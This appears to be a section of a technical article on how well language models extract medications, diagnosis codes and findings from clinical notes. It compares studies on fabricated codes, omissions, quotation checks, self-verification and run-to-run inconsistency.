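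Ogorek also ran a simple program that searched Google for each drug and picked the ATC code that came up most often. It gave an acceptable answer for 165 of the 200. It was right in 9 of the 15 cases where GPT-4o made a serious error, so a disagreement between the two would be a good reason for a person to check.

Based on these results, identifying common drug classes is fairly close to solved, but only at the second level. C09, for instance, contains both lisinopril and losartan, so a researcher can't tell from a correct C09 code which drug the patient took.

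### Writing codes from memory

The simplest way to get a full drug code is to ask the model for it. The model then writes the code a few characters at a time, and nothing restricts it to codes that exist. One wrong character can also produce the code for a different drug. For example, the ATC code for lisinopril is C09AA03, and the code for enalapril is C09AA02.

Lee and Lindsey (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* that models of the time struggled with ICD-10 codes. The review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* cites a test in which GPT-3.5 assigned ICD-10 codes to intensive care notes with 29.7% accuracy before fine-tuning and 62.6% after.

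Much newer models still make many errors. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested three on hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the test, the models received the exact phrases to code and only had to supply the SNOMED CT numbers:

| Model | Correct code | Real code, wrong concept | Code does not exist |
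|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

"Does not exist" means the code is missing from the March 2025 US edition. Some of these codes were out of date or came from another country's edition, and others were made up. When the models chose the phrases themselves, the share of non-existent codes was slightly lower, at 11% to 18%, perhaps because they could skip phrases they didn't know how to code. A concept's frequency made almost no difference.

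A hospital can catch every non-existent code by checking the model's codes against the official list. But that would remove only 14% of Claude Opus's answers, and almost half of the rest would still be wrong.

The middle column probably overstates the problem. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to add labels to the test set. They acknowledge that this favours their product. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than the label would also have been marked wrong. The last column is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the labels. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may have memorised more codes.

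### Choosing from a list

In 2024, Soroush and colleagues published a paper calling language models "poor medical coders". Another paper from that year has the title *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*. The usual tool is a search engine that finds likely codes and lets the model choose among them. For "T2DM", the two methods compare as follows:

| Step | From memory | From retrieved candidates |
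|---|---|---|
| Find the phrase | the model copies "T2DM" from the note | the same |
| Look for codes | no search | software returns the codes whose names are closest in meaning |
| Give the code | the model writes out a number | the model picks a code from the list, or none |
| Main risk | a wrong or non-existent code | the correct code is not on the list |
| When the codes change | the model may still use old ones | the hospital updates the list |

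The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. As with drug attributes, errors compound over the steps. If a system finds 90% of phrases, the search returns the right code for 60% of those, and the model then picks it 95% of the time, only 51% of the phrases get the right code. A better model would hardly help, because most of the errors come from the search.

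Language models can select medical codes from search results very well. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, using 437 Brazilian Portuguese search phrases and a primary care classification of about 1,300 codes. Always taking the first search result gave an F1 of 0.80. The best models reached 0.87, and most almost never gave an invalid code. This improvement is modest, so most of the performance came from the search engine. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters struggled even to follow the format.

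Born and colleagues got a very different result. Retrieval almost eliminated non-existent codes, with the two Claude models producing one each and GPT-5.2 producing none. But F1 fell to 19–23%, compared with 44–61% when the models found the phrases and wrote the codes from memory.

The search engine probably explains most of this. de Almeida and colleagues searched 73,563 expressions, more than 50 for each code, including slang and acronyms, and showed their models at least ten results. Born and colleagues searched only the formal names of SNOMED CT concepts and showed the model five. An abbreviation such as "T2DM" looks nothing like "Diabetes mellitus type 2 (disorder)", and if the right concept isn't among the five, the model cannot choose it. Born and colleagues did not try to optimise the search, so their result is weak evidence against retrieval in general. Retrieval also did better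 than memory on their other measure, the dataset's official score for how well the coded text overlaps with the labels, with 12% to 15% against 5% to 9%.

Expanding abbreviations before the search should help, and *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* describes a system that does so. But a mistake in the expansion carries through to the search. If the first step expands the HLD injection to "hyperlipidaemia", the search will return a valid code for the wrong concept.

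Models are much better at recognising codes than at recalling them. In *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), large open-weight models answered 94.5% of the easiest multiple-choice questions on ICD-10-CM codes correctly. The smallest models answered only 41.4% correctly, which is a concern for hospitals that want to run everything on a cheap computer. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind, using models of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. Almost all the output was valid JSON, but the ICD-10-CM codes were unreliable, and adding examples made the results worse. Retrieval found some codes that the models had missed, but the extra text often filled the prompt's available space and lowered overall accuracy.

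Full diagnosis coding is therefore still far from solved, with or without retrieval. Drugs are easier to code, because a model can write the generic name in plain words and ordinary software can then look up the code. Ogorek gives an example of why the model is still useful. Searching the official ATC index for "apo-domperidone", a manufacturer's version of the drug, returns nothing, while "domperidone" returns three entries.

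## Unsupported, missing and altered entries

F1 treats all errors alike. A drug the patient never took counts as one false positive, and so does a correct drug with a slightly wrong dose. Anyone who uses the extracted table also needs to know which errors it contains, because different kinds of error have different causes, and a check that catches one kind can miss another completely.

### Kinds of error

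The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, the dataset drawn from MIMIC discharge summaries, sorted its errors into types. These are real examples:

| Type | Definition | Text in the note | Extracted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | the note does not support the entry | "Stents x2" | coronary artery stents |
| Omission | the note states something that the output lacks | "Insulin SC", on a sliding scale | none |
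| Clinically altered meaning | the entry resembles the text but would mislead a clinician | calcium with vitamin D, "500 mg(1,250mg)" | dose of 1,250 mg |
| Wrong attribute | a field such as dose or frequency is wrong | furosemide, one tablet "ONCE (Once) for 1 doses" | once a day, with no end date |
| Ambiguity | the note does not settle whether the entry is right | simethicone "40-80 mg" | strength 40–80 mg, dose 80 mg |

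The stents could have been in another artery, since the note does not give their location. In the calcium entry, 1,250 mg is the weight of the calcium carbonate, which supplies 500 mg of calcium. The furosemide entry wrongly records a single dose of the diuretic as an ongoing daily medication.

The categories overlap. The calcium entry also has a wrong dose field, and the furosemide entry would mislead a clinician. The total number of errors is therefore more reliable than the split between altered meanings and wrong attributes.

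The faulty table for the invented note contained three of these error types. Metformin had a wrong attribute ("BID" instead of "daily"), lisinopril had an altered meaning (active instead of discontinued), and the penicillin allergy was an omission. The table had no fabrications, because every drug and value came from somewhere in the note. An entry of "lisinopril 10 mg" would have been a fabrication.

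Other studies define these errors differently. *ExtractBench* counts a hallucination when the model fills a field that is empty in the reference standard, and an omission when the model leaves out a field that has a value in the reference. Software can apply this rule automatically, but the rule would class "coronary artery stents" as a wrong value rather than a hallucination, because the reference entry is "stents", not blank. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

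### How MIMIC-Note-Extract was built and checked

A team led from the Technical University of Munich released MIMIC-Note-Extract in October 2026. They started with 331,793 discharge summaries and kept 300,720 after removing other types of note and badly disordered reports. Software split each summary at its headings. De-identification had blanked out parts of some headings, so "Discharge ___" could introduce either the patient's condition or where they went next. Most of these cases could be resolved from the usual order of the sections, and the team settled the last 5,461 by hand.

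This left 16 usable sections. Ordinary code extracted three simple ones, such as gender, and the team kept three long narratives as plain text. Five others, including allergies, went to a language model only when the code could not handle them. The remaining five, including the admission and discharge medication lists, always went to a model.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, extracted both medication lists, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash processed four of the mixed sections. A schema constrained the output, and entries that failed validation triggered a retry. Model fees for the whole dataset were €1,895. The team repeatedly tested prompts on validation sets, so the system is zero-shot only in a loose sense.

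Three doctors then compared the extracted entries with the source text. For each of the ten sections that involved a model, they checked 171 cases, and two doctors independently checked 50 of these. That made 221 reviews per section and 13,744 judgements in all:

| | All ten sections | Discharge medications | Medications on admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 13,744 | 2,281 | 2,047 |
| Omissions | 231 | 21 | 11 |
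| Wrong attributes | 157 | 13 | 5 |
| Altered meanings | 42 | 4 | 0 |
| Fabrications | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 992 | 551 | 388 |

Another 10 errors concerned where a passage of test results began or ended. An error that both doctors noticed counts twice.

Omissions made up about half of the 454 errors, and fabrications about 3%. The true share of omissions may be higher, because a doctor comparing a plausible list with a long text can easily overlook missing items. Fabrications made up a larger share of the errors in discharge medications (7 of 45).

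Models also omitted facts more often than they invented them in two other kinds of task. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) had models answer questions about patient records. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 78% of the facts in the reference answers and GPT-5.4 gave 72%. In a sample of answers from several models, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* cites a manual review of 12,999 sentences from an experiment in which models wrote clinical notes. The review found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Missing information seems to be a larger problem in clinical records than invention, although public discussion of language models concentrates on invention.

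### From single entries to whole lists

In MIMIC-Note-Extract, 97.2% of discharge medication items were correct, but only 84.8% of cases had every item correct, so roughly one list in seven contained an error. The dataset has these lists for 285,926 admissions, and at that rate about 43,000 of them contain an error.

Most of the gap is simple arithmetic. After removing the ambiguous items, the doctors made 1,730 judgements in 221 reviews, or about eight per list. If each entry has a 97.2% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a whole list is right is

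$$0.972^{7.8}\approx 0.80.$$

The observed figure is a little higher. The same calculation for other sections shows why:

| Section | Items per case | Right by item | Right by case, if errors were independent | Right by case, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications on admission | 7.5 | 99.3% | 95% | 95.4% |
| Discharge medications | 7.8 | 97.2% | 80% | 84.8% |
| Past medical history | 12.3 | 95.2% | 55% | 72.8% |
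| Physical examination | 16.8 | 95.2% | 44% | 80.7% |

Errors in the longer sections cluster in certain cases. For example, a model that overlooks an entire examination may lose many entries from one patient's record without affecting the others. This clustering helps people who need complete records, because more records are fully correct than you would expect from the item-level figure, but a record with errors can have many of them. The gap is probably also partly due to differences in length between cases and the rule that an empty section counts as correct when nothing is missing.

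Both accuracy figures exclude the ambiguous items, which made up 24.2% of the judgements on discharge medications. Item-level accuracy would be about 74% if all of these items counted as errors and about 98% if they all counted as correct.

The true figure is probably near the top of that range. Much of the ambiguity arose because notes omitted a drug's strength. One doctor routinely marked such entries "ambiguous" and others approved them, but they agreed that the model had extracted everything the note contained. In the published agreement scores, "ambiguous" and "approved" count as the same answer, so the 97.1% agreement on discharge medications does not reflect this difference.

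Leaving out these items when evaluating the model is fair, because it cannot extract a strength that nobody wrote down. However, researchers still cannot use the entries to calculate doses. A separate "unclear in source" label would let users find them, whereas a blank field could also mean that the model missed something.

### Why models answer when the note is silent

Agrawal and colleagues noticed in 2022 that GPT-3 tended to give a substantial answer even when the right answer was "none". For example, it listed active drugs when asked for discontinued ones. A request for a list probably makes a list the most likely continuation, even when the request includes the words "if any".

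Newer models have the same tendency when the output format does not allow an empty answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that their input could not answer. One input was a customer support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. In free text, GPT-5.5 reported that the data was missing 98% of the time. When they had to fill required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented something every time.

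Adding an "insufficient evidence" option helped only the leading commercial models. None of the nine open-weight models used it. In a further test, constrained generation ensured that five open-weight models could choose the option, but none did in 203 trials on the three fields where models had invented entries. Usman used non-clinical texts designed to be unanswerable, so the rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary notes. The result is still a reason for caution in hospitals that run open-weight models locally.

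A schema can avoid much of this pressure. In MIMIC-Note-Extract, the fields for vital signs accept a number, a blank or a marker for redacted text. The doctors found no fabrications among 3,715 items from physical examinations. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, a study of breast cancer reports, also found that models could detect when a report did not mention a field. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21 false positives in 864 synthetic cases, typically where the wording was vague.

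Models also add unsupported entries when they use medical knowledge to guess at what a note leaves out. Stents usually go into coronary arteries, so "coronary" is a sensible guess, but the note does not contain it. ChatGPT was probably making the same kind of guess when it added "as needed for agitation" to a risperidone prescription. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a case from primary care in Africa, where a model stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration although the note did not mention hydration. A doctor may read that as a finding from an examination that never took place.

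Models may also guess at information missing from the text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), models rephrasing de-identified notes sometimes made up the names and dates that had been removed. The review *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* describes a similar problem in data extraction from clinical trial reports, and lists missing and implied information among the reported triggers. In one case, a model trained on randomised trials supplied typical trial details for papers that did not describe a trial.

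Developers sometimes want such guesses. In its prompt for physical examinations, the MIMIC-Note-Extract team told the model to identify unlabelled numbers by their normal range. For example, "98" among the vital signs is probably an oxygen saturation or a temperature. Whether an inference counts as a fabrication therefore depends partly on the instructions. The team also found that each new rule, however precise, made the model more likely to apply exceptions to simple entries that it would otherwise have got right.

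Some older models made up text. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* (He, Moldenhauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Google's FLAN-T5 without examples. The model found only 16 of 137 mentions of performance status, a measure of how well a cancer patient copes with daily life, and produced snippets that did not occur in the notes. The researchers wrote rules by hand instead. FLAN-T5 dates from 2022, and its results are of historical interest only.

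### Long notes and missing entries

Models often miss information in long texts, and its position can affect whether they find it. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) tested six models on questions about long patient records. They were right 59.5% of the time when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record, but 37.6% when it lay 70–80% of the way through. Both figures have margins of error of more than ten points, so the exact low point is uncertain.

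Other studies found that length had much smaller effects. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest. The accuracy of Llama-Poro-2, a Finnish-adapted model of the same size, fell from 92.6% to 6.2%, but this was because the longest records exceeded the amount of text it could accept. *MedicalBench* found essentially no correlation between note length and accuracy (r = 0.02).

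The difference may be due to the tasks. In MedicalBench, the model judges whether a note documents one named concept, and in the Finnish study it answers specific questions. Both tasks specify what to look for. A model that must list everything in a long note doesn't have that guidance, and it also has to write a long answer.

The rephrasing study fits this explanation, since its models had to reproduce whole notes. In one comparison on notes of more than 2,000 words, the models kept 31% of the facts when they processed each note in one piece and 79% when they processed it in chunks. Precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with chunking, partly because a model given one chunk may guess at context that is in another. In a second comparison, recall rose much less, from 0.72 to 0.78.

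For medications, splitting at section headings is a sensible compromise because it shortens the text but keeps a list with its heading. This may be one reason why a cheap model missed so few drugs in MIMIC-Note-Extract, which uses this method. MIMIC-Note-Extract did not structure the narrative of the hospital stay, where drug changes are harder to follow.

### What each defence can catch

Developers can change the question, the permitted answers or the checks that follow. None of these measures works against every type of error:

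| Defence | Fabrications | Omissions | Altered meanings and wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first whether the item exists | prevents some | can cause them | no effect |
| Permit "not stated" | prevents some | can cause them | no effect |
| Require a quotation and search for it in the note | catches invented text | cannot catch them | catches them only if the value is not in the quotation |
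| Require a line number | helps a person check | cannot catch them | helps a person check |
| Have a model check each entry against the note | catches some | cannot catch them | catches some |
| Have a model search the note again for missing entries | can cause them | catches some | no effect |

Agrawal and colleagues suggested first asking whether an item exists. For the invented note, the system would use the prompt "Does the note mention any discontinued medication?" and request a list only if the answer was yes. They did not test the idea. A wrong "no" would omit every discontinued drug in the note.

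*Medical Information Extraction with Large Language Models*, by Fornasiere, Brunello and colleagues, reports the closest test, in which the small open-weight model Mistral 7B built timelines from discharge summaries. In one version, the model counted the events before listing them. Recall for dates rose from 0.59 to 0.64, but precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76, so the overall gain was tiny. This is weak evidence either way, because counting events is different from checking whether there are any.

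Permitting "not stated" has almost no downside and should be the default. Making a field optional or allowing an empty list has the same effect. Usman's results suggest that developers should test whether their model uses the option. They can do this without labelled notes by deleting every mention of a drug from a note and checking whether the model still returns that drug.

### Checking a quotation

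A quotation check requires the model to copy the words that support each entry. Ordinary software then searches the note for those words, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. If the words are missing, the system rejects the entry or asks the model to try again. A stricter version also checks that the extracted value appears in the quotation.

Here is how the check would treat the faulty table for the invented note, if the model quoted the correct sentence each time:

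| Entry | Quotation | Is the quotation in the note? | Is the value in the quotation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| metformin, BID | "Cont metformin 500 mg PO daily for T2DM" | yes | no, so the check catches it |
| lisinopril, active | "Lisinopril d/c'd 2/2 cough" | yes | cannot tell, because status is a category |
| penicillin, missing | none | nothing to check | nothing to check |

The stricter version would also flag "coronary" in the stent entry. But it would reject correct entries whenever the schema changes the wording, as when "daily" becomes "QD". It would miss the calcium error, because "1,250mg" is in the text. To assess the furosemide entry, it would have to distinguish the meaning of "once" from that of "once a day".

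*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested quotation checking as part of a larger system. The system used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to decide whether notes documented any of six symptoms or a family history of bowel cancer. One clinician labelled the test set of 4,033 pairs, each made up of a note and a finding. For each "yes", the model had to supply evidence from the note. Software compared that evidence with the text, and the model then judged whether the evidence supported the finding.

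The system flagged 367 of its own answers. Only 8 had evidence with no basis in the note, 46 had evidence that weakly matched the text, and 13 had no evidence. In 222, the evidence failed the model's own review on clinical grounds. In one example, the system answered "yes" to abdominal pain but supported it with an accurate quotation about rectal bleeding, an error that could not be detected by searching the note for the quotation.

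A flagged answer may still be right, and the system kept its original answer in 226 of the 367 cases. Still, the gap between 8 and 222 suggests that even a small model misuses real text far more often than it invents text.

Strong models now copy text so accurately that checking only whether quotations match the source will rarely reveal an error. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer questions about clinical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but an automated judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, only 69% of the quotations were exact.

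The guidelines supported most of the claims, although the original quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the claims had at least partial support, and the share with full support rose to 85.1% when Zhang and colleagues searched the same guidelines for better quotations. The original quotations were often too short to cover everything in a sentence. A medication table can have the same problem, since "metformin 500 mg" supports the drug and the dose but not the frequency. A developer can ask for one quotation that covers the whole row or a separate one for each field.

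A model can also cite line numbers, which are shorter than quotations. Fornasiere and colleagues numbered the lines of each note and had the model give the line for every drug, so that a clinician could look it up. A line number is harder to check automatically than a quotation, because almost any number matches a real line. Fornasiere and colleagues did not measure how often the line numbers were right, although the i2b2 labels they used give the position of every entry.

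Their other results show that such references would have helped little with the main problem, which was missed information. With no examples, Mistral 7B's best precision for drug names was 0.96, but its recall was only 0.39. By the usual definitions, that recall means the model missed about three in five of the drugs, although Fornasiere and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model often generated information absent from the notes.

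### Checking the answer again

A second pass can look for missing entries as well as wrong ones. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, had the same model work in four steps:

1. Extract a list from the note.
2. Read the note again and add anything missing.
3. Quote the evidence for each entry.
4. Remove entries that the evidence does not support.

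In the paper's illustration, the second step adds "liver fibrosis" to a list of diagnoses. The third step finds the relevant passage, which shows that doctors had ruled out the condition, and the fourth step removes it from the list.

They tested the method on Agrawal and colleagues' medication status snippets, with five worked examples in the first prompt. The scores for drug names with GPT-3.5 were:

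| Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| With the search for missing entries | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 |
| With the removal of unsupported entries | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| All four steps | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 |

For notes with 1,000 true drug entries, these scores imply that the search for missing entries would find about 18 more drugs but add about 57 wrong entries. The removal step would then delete most of the wrong entries, along with about as many correct drugs as the search added. Overall, the full process would leave about 14 fewer wrong entries than a single extraction but would find no more drugs.

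The search worked better on long documents. When GPT-4 assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, all four steps together raised recall from 0.45 to 0.50 without lowering precision. A first reading probably misses more in a long document, which leaves more for a second reading to find.

VERGE's results are similar to those for drug names. Checking and correcting the answers raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849, which means about 88 false positives instead of 153. The corrections fixed 98 labels but made 35 correct ones wrong. Recall barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.702, so the system still missed about 209 of the 702 findings in the notes.

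This was despite two checks on the model's "no" answers. VERGE searches the note for relevant terms whenever the model answers "no", and it flagged 189 possible misses. Hooman and colleagues also re-examined the "no" answers with the lowest model confidence. Of 571 such answers, 53 were real misses. The review recovered 5 of them and created 35 new false positives.

A model's size affects whether a second pass helps. Hsu, Abou Baker and Handmann (2026), in *Enhancing Generative Information Extraction with Two-step Validation*, had language models correct the output of a small trained model on product descriptions. On one dataset, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 70% when it extracted directly from the text and 73% when it corrected the small model's output. For Llama 3.2 3B, F1 fell from 53% to 46%. The texts were not clinical, but a hospital with a small local model should check that the extra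 step does not make its results worse.

Adding a separate model as a judge may not solve the problem of omissions either. The title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests that such judges are better at confirming what is there than at noticing what is missing. For medication lists, simple code may work better. The insulin that MIMIC-Note-Extract missed was item 18 in a numbered list. A program could have found the gap by comparing the list's numbers with the table's rows, without interpreting the note's text.

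## Inconsistent answers to the same note

Suppose a hospital runs the invented note through its system on Monday, and the table lists lisinopril as discontinued. On Tuesday, the table for the same note lists it as active. The model may have answered an identical request differently, or someone may have reworded the prompt, exported the note in a different layout or switched to another version of the model. The hospital can detect all four kinds of inconsistency without labelled notes by comparing the two tables, but the comparison won't show which table is right, if either is.

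### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next, even at temperature 0, where the model makes no random choices. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding, combined with the way servers handle many requests at once.

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

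A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes. The probabilities it calculates for one hospital's note therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. The difference is usually too small to matter. But if "active" and "discontinued" are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

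Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked the open-weight model Qwen3 235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A long medication table has much more room to diverge in this way than a one-word answer.

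Newer models still give inconsistent answers to the same question. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, asked four models three times each, at temperature 0, which kidney-protecting drugs were missing from the treatment of 100 invented patients. Grok 4.1 Fast named the same drug classes all three times for 89% of the patients, GPT-5.4 for 82%, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 81% and DeepSeek R1 for only 60%. Extraction is probably more stable than this, because copying facts from a note is easier than judging what a doctor should have prescribed.

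### What running the model locally fixes

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same parameters indefinitely. It can also process one note at a time, so that other requests don't affect the result. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, cite experiments in which hosted models gave different answers despite fixed seeds, while local models were much more reproducible.

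A locally hosted model can still give inconsistent answers, because vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, also groups requests into batches. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. A later project, LLM-42, slows down mainly the requests that need identical answers, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

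New hardware can change the answers too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a model's outputs varied with the type and number of graphics processors. Storing numbers at higher precision largely removed these differences. The study found the problem especially pronounced in models that reason before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. A hospital that replaces its server should therefore compare old and new outputs, even if the model is the same.

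None of these measures makes a model more accurate. A fully deterministic system that misreads "d/c'd" will misread it identically every time.

### Ten runs on lung disease notes

Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, measured both consistency and accuracy on notes about interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. They asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had sarcoidosis, about the latest clinic note of each of 100 Stanford patients. Each model answered every question ten times per note, for a total of 10,000 answers per model.

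Three specialists answered the same questions separately and then agreed on a reference answer. The prompts contained detailed rules but no worked examples. The test was zero-shot only in a loose sense, because the team had revised the prompts on ten other notes until GPT-4o got everything right.

For each question and note, run-to-run agreement is the share of the ten runs that gave the majority answer. Tossing a coin would score about 62% on this measure, so 93% is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues' main results give agreement as a range for each group of models:

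| Model | Run-to-run agreement | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93–100% | 97.5% | 0.955 | 0.970 |
| o1 | 93–100% | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.948 |
| o3-mini | 93–100% | 97.2% | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93–100% | 97.0% | 0.944 | 0.965 |
| o1-mini | 93–100% | 96.6% | 0.960 | 0.937 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | near 100% | 95.5% | 0.950 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o | near 100% | 95.5% | 0.957 | 0.903 |
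| GPT-4 | near 100% | 94.4% | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| GPT-4o mini | near 100% | 94.2% | 0.946 | 0.875 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | near 100% | 92.0% | 0.959 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | near 100% | 90.6% | 0.895 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | near 100% | 70.2% | 0.535 | 0.938 |

The five most accurate models were also the least consistent. All five were reasoning models run at a temperature of 1, while the others ran at 0. The specialists averaged 96.2%, and the top seven models did not differ significantly from them. The specialists' score is somewhat inflated because they also set the reference answers.

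A hospital that checks a model only by repeating questions can miss errors, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answers almost every time, but nearly half of its "yes" answers were wrong. On the sarcoidosis question, it was right only 45.2% of the time, while every other model scored close to 100%.

The hardest question was whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse, and accuracy on it was mostly between 80% and 90%. Some notes recorded more coughing in one section and "clinically stable" in another, partly because doctors had copied text from earlier visits. A model that always relies on the same section will answer consistently on such a note, even if that section is wrong.

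In a harder task, the two gpt-oss models had to name the type of lung disease, scored in seven categories. Accuracy was 91.1% for the larger model and 88.0% for the smaller, with standard deviations between runs of 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points. A single run of the smaller model could easily score anywhere from 82% to 94%, so someone who compares two prompts by running each once could pick the worse one.

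Some answers were also lists, such as "unclassifiable, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, HP". Chen and colleagues counted any answer containing "unclassifiable" as that category and otherwise took the first disease named. A different rule would have produced different scores from the same answers.

### Rewording the prompt

The comparison of prompt types on the CASI tasks showed that wording affects accuracy. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) examined how often wording changes the answer. He wrote three prompts that requested the same information from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries: one in continuous prose, one that asked for supporting quotations first, and one in the form of a questionnaire. He ran all three on 1,500 notes with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

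One field recorded the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories. GPT-5.4 changed its choice on about 12% of notes between any two prompts. Nano, tested on a larger sample, changed its choice on 26% to 32%. Many of the disagreements involved vague categories such as "other".

Differences in prompt wording may not explain all of the inconsistency. Murin argues that temperature 0 rules out random variation, but hosted models can still give different answers at that setting, and his main results don't include repeat runs of the same prompt for comparison.

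Another 17 fields recorded whether something was present, with the options "yes", "no" and "not documented". Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two prompts each produce "not documented" for 90% of notes and "yes" for the rest, and their answers agree on 95% of notes. Chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

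The median kappa between prompts was 0.68 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 for nano. For nano, only 1.9% of disagreements on 6,500 notes were between "yes" and "no", while more than two thirds were between "no" and "not documented". When Murin merged those last two answers, kappa rose to 0.91 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for nano.

Merging "no" and "not documented" is fine for a researcher who only wants to find patients with a condition. It would be dangerous for allergies, because "no allergies" means someone asked and "not documented" may mean nobody did. Murin suggests recording in a separate field whether the note addresses the topic.

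In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) varied the length of GPT-5.2's instructions and definitions and found only modest differences. The model only had to mark symptoms as present or absent, which avoids the distinction that caused most of Murin's disagreements. But they tested the variations on just ten notes, so they could easily have missed an effect.

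### The same records in four formats

*Serialisation Strategy Matters*, published in April 2026, tested whether a record's layout affects medication reconciliation, the task of establishing which drugs a patient currently takes. The 200 simulated patients had between 1 and 16 active drugs (median 5), and their records were in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Five open-weight models had to list each patient's active drugs from four versions of the record, for a total of 4,000 runs at temperature 0.

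The first version was the record's original JSON, and the second was a table. The third had a sentence for each drug, with the active ones first under their own heading. The fourth was a timeline, with one line per prescription from oldest to newest. The F1 scores were:

| Model | JSON | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
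| Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

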